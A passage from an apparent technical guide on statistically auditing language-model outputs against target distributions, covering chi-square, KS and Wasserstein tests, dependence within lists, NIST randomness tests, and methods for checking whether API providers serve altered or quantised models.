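Suppose the tolerance is a gap of 0.05, which for heights is equivalent to an error of 1.25 cm in the mean. With 10,000 outputs, an observed D of at most 0.05 − 0.0136 = 0.036 supports the conclusion that the true gap is below 0.05.

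The table shows how the largest acceptable D depends on the number of outputs.

| Outputs | Half-width of the 95% band | Largest D that shows a gap below 0.05 | Average D of a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| 3,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.003 |

With 1,000 outputs, even a perfect sampler would almost never pass. With 3,000, it would pass about 95% of the time. Using more than 3,000 outputs mainly helps models with a small but acceptable error. A model with a true gap of 0.03 would almost always fail with 3,000 outputs and usually pass with 10,000.

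With UnpredictaBench's 100 outputs, the half-width of the band is 0.136. For a perfect sampler to pass 95% of the time, the tolerance would have to be about 0.27. That is larger than the gap between the target height distribution and the distribution from a model with the right mean but a third of the intended standard deviation.

These calculations assume that the auditor computes D from the target's formula. If the auditor used reference draws instead, the margin for 10,000 outputs would be wider, but only by about a tenth with a million draws.

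Generating outputs is the most expensive part of testing. UnpredictaBench needs 44,800 calls per model to cover its 448 tasks, and a sample of 10,000 for a single target would take nearly a quarter as many. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between testing many targets roughly and showing that a model is accurate on a few.

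## Numbers written in one response: tests that assume independent draws

The critical values of the chi-square and KS tests and the noise floor of W1 assume independent draws. When a model writes 1,000 numbers in one response, those numbers may not be independent.

None of the three measures depends on the order of the outputs, because chi-square uses only the counts, and KS and W1 use only the sorted values. Suppose a model is asked to simulate 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The output has exactly 500 of each, so χ², D and W1 are all zero, even though every value after the first few is predictable.

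Dependence matters even to an auditor who doesn't care about order, because it changes how much the counts vary by chance.

### Repetition makes a correct distribution fail

Suppose a model draws 500 answer positions correctly and writes each one twice. Every expected count doubles, and so does every gap between observed and expected counts, so χ² is twice what it was for the original 500 draws. With four categories, it averages 6 instead of 3. The test at α = 0.01 rejects when χ² exceeds 11.34, so it now rejects whenever the original draws had a χ² above 5.67. This happens about 13% of the time, instead of 1%, even though the original draws were correct.

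Duplicated draws distort the other two measures in the same way. When every draw appears twice, a KS test against the target's formula rejects about 14% of the time instead of 1%, and the noise floor of W1 rises by a factor of √2. The 1,000 outputs carry only as much information as 500 independent ones, so their effective sample size is 500.

Weaker dependence has a smaller effect. If a model simulating fair coin tosses repeats its previous value 60% of the time, the correlation ρ between neighbouring values is 0.2. In a long list, this multiplies the variance of the number of heads by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or 1.5, and the chi-square test at α = 0.01 rejects about 3.5% of the time. If the model instead switches 60% of the time, ρ is −0.2, the variance falls by a third, and the test rejects less than 0.2% of the time.

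Moore (1982), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi Squared Tests of Fit*, proved that the chi-square test confounds positive correlation with a lack of normality for a broad class of normally distributed sequences. Gleser and Moore (1983), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi-Squared and Empiric Distribution Tests of Fit*, extended the result to other tests designed to detect any kind of departure from the target distribution. A rejected batch may therefore have the wrong distribution, positively dependent values, or both.

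### Outputs that fit too well

Models often make the opposite error and balance their lists too evenly. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study of dice rolls in which GPT-4 gave up independence between rolls to keep its numbers looking uniform. Such lists pass an ordinary chi-square test, as does an answer key that uses each letter equally often.

GPT-4o's batch for a coin that should give 1 with probability 0.7 looks like an example. Zhao and colleagues report a W1 of 0.00004, which for a coin is the difference between two shares of 1s. If one of those shares were the target of 0.7, the fit would be suspiciously good. In 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler's share of 1s is typically off by 0.012. It comes within 0.00004 of the target only with exactly 700 ones, which happens less than 3% of the time.

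However, 0.00004 can't be the distance from 0.7, because the share of 1s among about 1,000 outputs is either exactly 0.7 or at least about 0.0001 away from it. It is more likely the distance from the share of 1s in the reference draws, which seems to have been about 68%. For example, 682/1,003 and 680/1,000 differ by about 0.00004. GPT-4o never saw the reference draws, so such a close match would be luck and is no evidence of balancing.

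Reference draws can also hide a fit that is too good. If a model wrote 1,000 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, its D against the uniform formula would be 0.0005, whereas a perfect sampler averages 0.027. Against 1,000 reference draws, the random error in those draws would raise the model's D to about 0.027. About one perfect sampler in six would score that low in the two-sample test, so the result would look unremarkable.

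### Mendel's peas and the lower tail of chi-square

The best-known case of data that fit too well comes from genetics. Gregor Mendel bred peas from 1856 to 1863 and reported counts close to simple ratios such as 3:1. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher calculated χ² for each experiment and added up the results. If the experiments are independent, the total also follows a chi-square distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the sum of those for each experiment. The table uses the figures reprinted in Pires and Branco's *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2010).

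| Experiments | Expected χ² | Observed χ² | Chance of a fit this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.3 | 5% |
| Egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.13% |
| Variation between plants | 20 | 12.5 | 10% |
| Total | 84 | 41.6 | 0.007% |

Only one of the six groups is extreme on its own, but the total is about half of what would be expected by chance. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and estimated the chance of such a good overall fit at about 2 in 100,000, lower than Fisher's estimate of 7 in 100,000.

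Fisher suspected an assistant of Mendel's "who knew too well what was expected". He also noted that invented data tend to fit too well, because most people underestimate how often large deviations occur by chance. Pires and Branco defend Mendel with a model of unconscious bias. According to the summary in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016), Mendel may have run several experiments and reported only those that best fitted his theory. Generating several batches from a model and publishing only the best-fitting one makes the fit look too good in the same way.

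Adding up χ² values works for language models too. Suppose a model writes 20 separate sets of exam questions, and the answer positions in each set have a χ² of 1.5. A perfect sampler would fit at least that well about a third of the time, so no single set is suspicious. But the total is 30, while a perfect sampler would average 60 and would get a total of 30 or less with a probability of only about 0.0004.

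### Testing the order of the outputs

Engineers who check random-number generators have long tested the order of the numbers as well as their frequencies. NIST, the US standards institute, published a widely used collection of 15 tests for sequences of 0s and 1s as SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010). The first test compares the numbers of 0s and 1s, and is equivalent to a chi-square test on two categories. Others check the longest run of 1s, the frequency of short patterns, or periodic repetition.

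The runs test is the simplest test of order. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same value, so 0011101 has four runs. In n independent bits with a share π of 1s, the number of runs is approximately normal, with

mean = 2nπ(1 − π) and standard deviation = 2√n · π(1 − π)

For 1,000 fair bits, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 15.8. The table shows the results that the frequency test and the runs test would give for the earlier examples.

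| How the model writes 1,000 bits | Average χ² of the counts | Typical number of runs | Standard deviations from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair draws | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 0 | 1,000 | +31.6 |
| Switches 60% of the time | 0.67 | 600 | +6.3 |
| Repeats 60% of the time | 1.5 | 400 | −6.3 |
| Writes each draw twice | 2 | 250 | −15.8 |

The runs test easily detects all four kinds of dependence, including the two that make the counts fit better than they should.

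NIST's version applies only to a fair coin. If the share of 1s is too far from one half, the software sets the p-value to zero without counting the runs. For a coin with a 70% chance of 1, the auditor can put the observed share into the formulas, which gives a mean of about 420 runs and a standard deviation of about 13.

Other targets need a small conversion. For heights, the auditor can write 1 for each height above the target's median and 0 for each one below it, then count runs. For answer positions, the auditor can split a list of 1,000 letters into 500 pairs and run a chi-square test on the 16 possible pairs, each with an expected count of 31.25. If the model wrote every letter twice in a row, only AA, BB, CC and DD would occur, and χ² would be at least 1,500, compared with an average of 15 for a perfect sampler.

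The pair test also rejects a list in which the letters are independent but have the wrong frequencies. To test order alone, the auditor can shuffle the model's list thousands of times and count how often a shuffled list has a pair statistic at least as large as the original's.

### Judging many sequences together

NIST recommends testing many sequences and then checking two things. One is the share of sequences that pass. At α = 0.01, the accepted range for m sequences is

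0.99 ± 3√(0.99 × 0.01 / m)

With 1,000 sequences, the acceptable proportion of passes runs from 0.9806 to 0.9994, so between 981 and 999 should pass. If all 1,000 pass, that is also a warning sign, because a perfect generator would produce that result only about 4 times in 100,000.

The other check is whether the p-values are uniform. For a perfect sampler and a continuous test statistic, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Rukhin and colleagues divide that range into ten equal bins, count the p-values in each, and run a chi-square test with nine degrees of freedom on the counts. They accept the sequences if the resulting p-value is at least 0.0001. They require at least 55 sequences, which keeps the expected count in each bin above 5.

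This check detects outputs that fit too well, because their p-values cluster near 1. Suppose 100 batches all pass their frequency test, but 30 of the p-values are above 0.9 and the rest are spread evenly. The χ² for the bin counts is then about 44, above the cut-off of 33.7. The check is unsuitable for very short lists, where the test statistic can take only a few values and even a perfect sampler's p-values are not uniform. With a very large number of sequences, it can reject good generators because the p-values are only approximate.

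### The status of the NIST suite and the alternative, TestU01

NIST (2022) decided to revise the suite, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. A weak generator can pass every test and still be predictable to someone who knows how it works. NIST also planned to support shorter sequences and to consider how independent the tests are of one another. In May 2026, the 2010 edition was still current and marked for revision. *Testing the Tests* documents errors to correct, including imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and bugs in the official software.

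The cryptographic objection matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether a model's coin tosses look independent. Sequence length is a bigger obstacle, because many of the p-values rely on approximations for sequences of a thousand to ten million bits, and a model's response may contain only a few hundred.

TestU01, a software library that Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard published in 2007, lets users choose the parameters and sample size of each test. NIST's suite has fixed parameters, which *Recommendations on Statistical Randomness Test Batteries for Cryptographic Purposes* (2024) criticises. TestU01 also has ready-made batteries of increasing severity. It flags p-values very close to 0 or 1 instead of calculating a pass share, and the user repeats a doubtful test with more data until the result is clear.

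TestU01's largest battery, BigCrush, uses about 270 billion numbers, far more than anyone would collect from a language model. But an auditor can still follow TestU01 in treating p-values near 1 as suspicious and repeating borderline tests on fresh data.

### Language models on the NIST tests

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Randomness and Entropy*, asked several older language models for 10,000 random integers up to 255. They ran the results through a tool with nine tests, mostly from the NIST suite, and did the same with four random number generators in Python.

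| Source | OK | Suspect | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python generators | 88–91% | 8–11% | 1–2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 30.6% | 13.9% | 55.6% |
| Phi-3, first run | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% |
| Phi-3, second run | 25.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 11.1% | 0% | 88.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B passed none of the tests. Python's generators scored below 100% because the tool counts a result as OK only if the p-value is between 0.1 and 0.99. Even a perfect sampler would score about 89%, so Python did as well as possible.

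The models clearly fail, but the evidence for their ranking is weak. Gemini's percentages correspond to 11 passes in 36 results, and Gemma's to one in nine. The lists also seem to have been much shorter than requested. Gemini's most frequent number appeared 16 times and the next two 15 times each, so even if each of the other 253 possible values had also appeared 15 times, the list would have held only 3,841 numbers. These counts also don't prove that Gemini favoured certain numbers, as Karanjai and colleagues suggest it did, because the most common value in 2,000 independent, uniform draws would typically appear 16 or 17 times.

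Karanjai and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token every time. The test is still meaningful, since Python's ordinary generator is also deterministic once it has a starting value, but the results may not carry over to the usual temperature of 1.0.

When Gemini could call a random-number generator, 10,000 numbers were almost evenly spread. But in a list of 100,000, the number 1 appeared 730 times when about 390 were expected, a gap of 17 standard deviations.

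The researchers ran the same tests on generated passwords, and no model had more than 44.4% of its results marked OK. Phi-3 and Gemma produced some plainly bad passwords, repeating whole passwords or parts of them. But the scores may exaggerate the problem. If the tool read the passwords as ordinary text, every character's eight-bit code began with a 0, and even random passwords would fail some of the tests.

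In a larger and more recent experiment, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026, *FLIPS*) asked 25 open-weight models, in 237 configurations, for random sequences of two symbols. Sequences of 0s and 1s passed 74% of the NIST tests on average, while sequences of other pairs, such as "car" and "sun", passed 46%. The responses were at most 500 tokens long, so even a perfect sampler might not reach 99% on these tests, but it would do equally well with every pair of symbols.

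Richardeau and colleagues also found that, for most pairs, the probabilities of the two symbols were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. The preceding text had usually nearly determined the next symbol before it was sampled. The resulting patterns were distinctive enough for a classifier given 32 responses to identify the right configuration out of 237 in 77% of cases.

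### Auditing a model that writes lists

The simplest way to get independent outputs is to generate each one in a separate call. The outputs can still repeat each other, but the repetition is then a fault in the distribution. For example, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B often began its random strings with "K7mP9xQ2", although each string came from a separate call. The usual tests remain valid for detecting this kind of repetition.

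If users will ask for lists, the auditor has to test lists. Besides testing the order within each list, the auditor should generate the whole list again in separate calls. Lists from separate calls are independent even if the values within a list depend on one another, so the variation between lists shows how much chance affects the result.

Suppose a model writes 20 lists of 100 coin tosses, and 52% of all 2,000 tosses are heads. If the tosses were independent, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, and the model would pass at α = 0.05. But if the share of heads varies between lists with a standard deviation of 1 point, instead of the 5 points expected from independent tosses, the standard error of the average is 1/√20 = 0.22 points, and 52% is about nine standard errors from 50%. The model has a small but real bias, which the ordinary test missed because the model keeps each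 list close to 52% heads.

With a standard deviation of 10 points between lists, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and 52% would be well within the range expected by chance. The lists would still be faulty, because their shares of heads would vary twice as much as those of a fair coin.

The first value of each list is worth testing separately because the model has no earlier values to balance it against. The first values of 200 separate lists are 200 independent draws, so the auditor can use the ordinary chi-square or KS test on them.

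## Text and outputs made of several numbers: which tests keep their power

The outputs so far were single values, such as a letter or a height. If each output is a paragraph, the same one may never occur twice, so a chi-square test has no repeated outputs to count. The KS test and the Wasserstein-1 distance need values that can be ordered from lowest to highest, and paragraphs can't be. The auditor first has to reduce each output to something simpler, and the test can detect only the differences that remain in the simplified outputs.

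An example is checking whether a paid service runs the language model it advertises. Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. To save money, some quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer bits, which slightly changes the probabilities of its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The copy's completions are the reference draws, and the null hypothesis is that both sets of completions come from the same distribution.

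### Why counting identical texts fails

Gao and colleagues compared five tests. Three count identical completions. The first is a chi-square test on whole completions. The second uses the L1 distance between the two samples, which is twice their total variation distance. The third checks whether identical texts are more common within each sample than between the two. The other two also take partial matches into account.

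With ten completions for each of 25 prompts, each sample contains 1,125 pairs of completions that answer the same prompt. Suppose two completions that have been identical so far have a 50% chance of sharing the next token (a word or part of a word). After five tokens, about 35 pairs would still be identical. After ten tokens there would be about one, and after 20 almost certainly none.

Once every completion is unique, the counts carry no information. In the version of chi-square that Gao and colleagues used, a text that occurs a times in one sample and b times in the other contributes an amount proportional to

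((a − b)² − a − b) / (a + b)

For a text that occurs only once, this is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. If every text occurs only once, χ² is therefore 0 and L1 is 2, its maximum, whatever the two models generated. In the experiments, the power of these tests rose slightly as completions grew from one token to five, then fell steeply as they grew to 50.

### A kernel test in steps

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. The best of the five tests uses a kernel that counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. This score is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ.

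Suppose the trusted copy writes "the cat sat" and "the dog sat", and the service writes "a cat slept" and "a dog slept". No two of these texts are identical. But the two reference texts match at two positions, and so do the two texts from the service, while a reference text and a service text match at only 0.5 positions on average. The test combines these averages into an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions:

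MMD = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

Here the result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. When there are several prompts, the test compares only completions of the same prompt.

Gao and colleagues simulated the p-value by drawing both samples from the trusted copy 1,000 times. A permutation test also works and needs no extra completions. With only four texts, though, it can't give strong evidence of a difference, because they split into two pairs in only three ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

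In the main experiment, the models continued Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens. Some altered versions were quantised, and others were watermarked, leaving a hidden statistical pattern in their word choices. With an average of ten completions per prompt and α = 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of the five tests. The table shows its power for six of the models.

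| Model | Watermark | 4-bit quantisation | 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

Against 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2, the power is barely above the 5% rate of false alarms, so a pass means little.

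Larger changes are easier to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models with each other, the test nearly always distinguished them, except for pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. The test also had more than 50% power to detect one round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

### What the Hamming kernel can't detect

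The Hamming statistic can also be written in terms of word frequencies. The MMD equals

Σ (p − q)²

where the sum runs over every position and every token, and p and q are the two models' probabilities of writing that token at that position. The test therefore compares frequencies position by position and ignores which words occur together. If one model writes "red car" and "blue van" equally often, and another writes "red van" and "blue car", all the frequencies agree and the MMD is zero.

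This limitation may explain the Hamming test's weak results for 16-bit versions of the models, which differ only slightly from the full-precision originals. Its power rose slowly as the samples grew, while other tests reached full power with enough completions.

A kernel that counts all shared substrings can detect any difference if the samples are large enough, but it is slow to compute and had less power than the Hamming kernel in small samples.

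Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Against watermarked Llama-3 8B, the test had 14% power with this kernel, compared with 100% with the Hamming kernel. The power is probably low because the kernel scores each pair as exp(−distance). Two texts that are ten edits apart score only 0.00005, so the test does little more than count identical texts.

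### Eleven of 31 services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. They rejected a service only if its completions differed from both the full-precision model and the 16-bit version, since both are in common use. They repeated each test on ten samples at α = 0.01 and required at least half of the repeats to reject.

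This rule makes false alarms very rare, but it also tends to pass any service against which the test has less than 50% power. Together AI, for example, passed every test although it disclosed that it used quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, as the paper states.)

Eight of the 11 services failed on Wikipedia passages, and the other three failed only on prompts that asked for code or answers to general questions.

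The MMD is a distance, so it also measures how large a difference is. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B service was 0.03 from the full-precision model, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which is a different model from a different company.

### Turning each text into one score

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces each text to a single number, so the tests for continuous targets apply again. For each prompt, the auditor requests one completion from the service and generates 100 with the trusted copy.

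At each position in a text, the trusted copy can rank all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the text. A text containing only the most likely tokens scores 0, and more surprising texts score higher. The logarithm prevents one rare token from dominating the average, because a rank of 10,000 counts as only 9.2.

The auditor then ranks the service's score among the 100 reference scores. If the service runs the right model, every rank is equally likely. Over many prompts, the ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, should therefore be uniform, even though some prompts lead to more surprising texts than others. Zhu and colleagues check this with the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions instead of using only the largest gap.

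### Randomised ranks

Different texts can have the same score, especially when they are short, so the service's score may tie with some of the reference scores. Zhu and colleagues break ties at random:

r = (number of reference scores below + U × number of ties) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If 30 reference scores are lower and 20 are tied, r falls somewhere between 0.30 and 0.50. A perfect service would get this tied score about 20% of the time, so spreading the result over a range of width 0.20 gives the right density.

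This method makes the ordinary KS test valid for counts, just as adding random fractions does for numbered characters. For a Poisson target with mean 5, the CDF is 0.440 at 4 and 0.616 at 5, so the auditor replaces an output of 5 with a random number between 0.440 and 0.616.

With only 100 reference scores, r is not quite uniform, because without ties it can take only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Adding 1 to the number of ties and dividing by 101 makes r exactly uniform, although the difference is negligible with 100 prompts.

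However, two auditors with the same texts can get different p-values because their random numbers differ. An auditor can repeat the randomisation to see whether a borderline result depends on the random numbers.

Since every rank has the same uniform distribution, the auditor can combine outputs from many different prompts or targets in a single test. But if the auditor samples each prompt only once, the test can't detect repetition. A service that generated one good completion for each prompt and returned it to every user would pass. The kernel test would detect this fault, because the ten completions of each prompt would be identical.

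### The score decides what the test can detect

Uniform ranks would imply that the service's distribution is correct if the score gave every possible text a different value, but no practical score does. The average log-rank, for example, is the same for a text whose tokens have ranks 1 and 2 as for one whose tokens have ranks 2 and 1.

Some scores are useless for certain targets. Suppose the trusted model chooses evenly among A, B, C and D, and the auditor scores each answer by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability. All four letters have the same score, so every answer ties with every reference answer and r equals the random number U. A service that always answers C therefore passes.

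Zhu and colleagues compared five candidate scores, including the log-likelihood and the average rank without the logarithm. In each of 500 trials, they took ten prompts with 50 completions from each model and measured how well each score separated the two models' texts. The average log-rank worked best. They chose it partly by testing on a pair of models also used in their main experiments, which may have slightly favoured their test.

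### Power of the rank, kernel and KS tests

In the main comparison, each test used 100 completions from the service. The rank test used 100 prompts, while the kernel test used ten prompts with ten completions each. The KS test used the same completions and log-rank scores as the rank test, but compared the scores directly instead of ranking them within each prompt.

Zhu and colleagues varied the altered model's share of completions from 0 to 100%. The table gives the power at α = 0.05, averaged over that range.

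| Altered model | Rank test | Kernel test | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.6% |

The rank test's 4.9% is no higher than its false-alarm rate, so it didn't detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. It did better than the other tests on all three 4-bit models and on models with a hidden system prompt, which is extra instructions that the user can't see. On the hidden-prompt models, its average power was 86 to 90%, compared with 85 to 87% for the KS test and 75 to 82% for the kernel test.

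The rank test led less consistently on other prompts. On code and mathematics, it had the highest power in six of eight comparisons, although the figure in the paper's text is seven. These comparisons exclude the 8-bit Gemma and Mistral models, which no test detected reliably.

The rank test also used more information than the kernel test. It used 10,000 reference completions and the trusted copy's token probabilities, while the kernel test used only the texts, with apparently just 100 reference completions.

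The KS test was at a disadvantage because it pooled the scores from all prompts. Differences between prompts widen the pooled distribution, so a small difference between models is harder to detect. The pooled test also rejects less often than it should. When the service ran the correct model on different hardware, the test rejected in at most 0.4% of trials instead of the intended 5%, probably because both samples contained the same prompts in equal proportions, which made them more alike than independent samples would be. A KS test on the randomised ranks would have been a fairer comparison with the Cramér-von Mises test.

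The kernel test rejected one Mistral service in every trial because of a trivial difference. The service left out the space at the start of each text, which moved every later character by one position. The rank test rejected the same service in only 18.8% of trials. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the kernel test's rejection rate fell to 21.1%.

Both methods test only whether the texts fit the reference distribution. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks in which the auditor and the service share the random seed used for sampling.

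### Asking for less text

Another way to keep a test's power is to request shorter outputs. If each completion is a single token, the Hamming kernel gives the same result as counting identical texts, because there is only one position to compare.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers. This works because the biases that make models fail as random-number generators, such as choosing certain numbers too often, differ from model to model.

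*AgentProv* (2026) instead offers the model several software tools that do the same job, typically four to six, and records which one it picks. The test combines the squared differences between the two sets of tool-choice shares over all prompts and uses permutation to get a p-value. Minor changes in wording should affect this test less, because they need not change which tool the model picks.

### Pairs of numbers with a correlation

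When an output consists of several numbers, each number can have the right distribution while their joint distribution is wrong. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for 1,000 pairs (X, Y) in which X and Y should each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5. They ran KS tests on X, on Y, and on Y in only those pairs where X was positive. The table gives the W1 distances in batch generation.

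| Model | X | Y | Y when X is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.29 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.31 | 0.23 (pass) | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.34 | 0.18 (pass) | 0.40 |

All three models passed on Y and failed the other two tests. With independent requests, they failed all three.

When X is positive, Y should average 0.5 × √(2/π), or about 0.40. If a model generated Y correctly but independently of X, the average would be 0 and W1 would be about 0.40. Gemma's distance matches this value, but that doesn't prove it generated Y independently of X, because its Y values were also somewhat off overall and its wrong X values affect which pairs the third test includes.

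Calculating the correlation is a more direct check. For 1,000 pairs drawn exactly from the target distribution, the sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.024, so an auditor could easily distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from 0.

### Testing in many directions

Suppose X and Y should be correlated, but a model generates them as independent standard normal values. If each variable's own distribution is correct, separate KS tests on X and Y can't detect the error, but a test on X − Y can. The standard deviation of X − Y should be 1 but is 1.41, so the largest gap between the two CDFs is 0.083. This is above the cut-off of 0.073 for 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws. The gap for X + Y is only 0.049, which is below the cut-off.

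X − Y and X + Y are projections, which reduce each pair to its position along a line. Two distributions with the same projections in every direction must be identical (the Cramér-Wold theorem). A sliced test therefore projects the outputs onto many random directions, measures a one-dimensional distance in each, and averages the results. Sliced KS uses the KS statistic as the distance, and sliced Wasserstein uses W1.

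In the example, the gap averages about 0.04 over all directions, half the gap for X − Y. The average also varies less by chance than a single D, so the ordinary KS critical values don't apply and the auditor has to simulate new ones.

### Which tests work best on simulated physics data

Particle physicists train generative models to replace slow simulations, and each output can contain dozens of numbers. *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) compares tests of such models. Besides the sliced tests, it includes an MMD test with a polynomial kernel and an averaged KS test, which takes the mean of the KS statistics for the separate numbers. It also includes the Fréchet Gaussian distance, which compares only the means, spreads and correlations of the two samples.

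The artificial targets were correlated normal distributions and mixtures of normal distributions, with 5, 20 or 100 numbers per output. The researchers also used 177,252 simulated jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. They altered each target in seven ways and increased the size of the alteration, ε, until the average test statistic reached its 5% critical value, where a test rejects roughly half the time.

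The table gives this value of ε for four of the alterations. A smaller ε means a more sensitive test. The target is a correlated normal distribution with 20 numbers per output, and each sample has 50,000 outputs. The last column gives the time needed to simulate the critical values from 10,000 pairs of samples.

| Test | Shifted means | Wider spreads | Weaker correlations | Added noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
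| Averaged KS | 0.048 | 0.029 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 2 min |
| Sliced KS | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.28 | 8 min |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.29 | 5 min |
| Fréchet Gaussian | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.0048 | 0.17 | 64 min |
| Kernel (MMD) | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.74 | 231 min |

The differences between tests are within the uncertainty of the measurements for shifted means and wider spreads, but large for correlations. Grossi and colleagues weakened the correlations by shuffling a share ε of the values of each number separately, which leaves the distribution of each number unchanged. The averaged KS test can't detect this. Its value of 1.03 arises because the researchers widened the spreads once ε exceeded 1, when no correlation was left to remove. The extra 0.03 is close to the 0.029 at which the test detects wider spreads.

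The Fréchet Gaussian distance was the most sensitive to weaker correlations, which it measures directly. It suits normal targets particularly well because their means, spreads and correlations describe them completely.

On the mixtures, the averaged KS test detected shifts in the means as small as 0.005, about a tenth of the 0.04 to 0.06 that most of the other tests could detect. Grossi and colleagues attribute this to the separate peaks in these distributions. The width of the peaks probably matters too. The researchers drew each peak's standard deviation at random between 0 and 1, so some peaks were likely very narrow, and a tiny shift moves much of a narrow peak past a given point.

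All of these tests are far less powerful than the best possible test, the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the outputs are under each of the two distributions. On the correlated normal target, it detected shifts in the means of 0.0056, about a ninth of the shift the other tests needed. They would need roughly 75 times as many outputs to match it. But the likelihood-ratio test requires the formulas of both distributions, so the auditor must know exactly how the model is wrong, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

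### Units and computing time

Like W1, a sliced Wasserstein distance depends on the units of each number. In the jet data, momentum and mass have much larger values than the angular measurement, so they dominate most projections. When Grossi and colleagues rescaled every number to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the smallest detectable change in the correlations fell from 0.31 to 0.05 for the sliced Wasserstein test and from 0.22 to 0.006 for the Fréchet Gaussian distance. Rescaling didn't affect the averaged KS test.

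The kernel test is slow because it compares every pair of outputs. With 50,000 outputs in each sample, there are 2.5 billion pairs between the two samples, plus the pairs within each sample. The one-dimensional tests mainly need to sort the values, which is much faster.

Timings also depend on the software. On the jet data, simulating the critical values took about two minutes for sliced Wasserstein and about half an hour for averaged KS, which had been the fastest test on the artificial target above. Grossi and colleagues say they couldn't run averaged KS as efficiently when they had to resample a fixed dataset.

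### How many directions a sliced test needs

The ordinary Wasserstein distance also works for outputs with several numbers, but its sampling error shrinks very slowly as the number of outputs, n, grows. With d numbers per output, the error falls roughly as n^(−1/d) when d is 3 or more. Halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many outputs if each has ten numbers, compared with four times as many if each has one.

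Tran and Schreuder proved that their permutation test based on the sliced distance avoids this problem. For outputs within a bounded range, the smallest difference it can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and no test can improve on that rate. Their result requires the number of directions to grow in proportion to n, because otherwise the random choice of directions limits the power.

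They then compared the sliced test with kernel tests on several problems. One was to distinguish points spread throughout a five-dimensional ball from points on its surface. The test with a Laplace kernel had the most power, followed by the sliced test, which clearly beat the test with a Gaussian kernel. A linear kernel did worst because it compares only the means, and both sets have the same mean. No kernel was best on every problem, while the sliced test usually did well without tuning.

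The exception was a shift in the mean of a normal distribution with 60 numbers per output, where all three kernels, including the linear one, had more power than the sliced test. Such a shift is hard to detect with random directions because in 60 dimensions an average direction captures only about a tenth of the shift's length. With 140 outputs in each sample, using more directions steadily increased the sliced test's power but also took more computing time.
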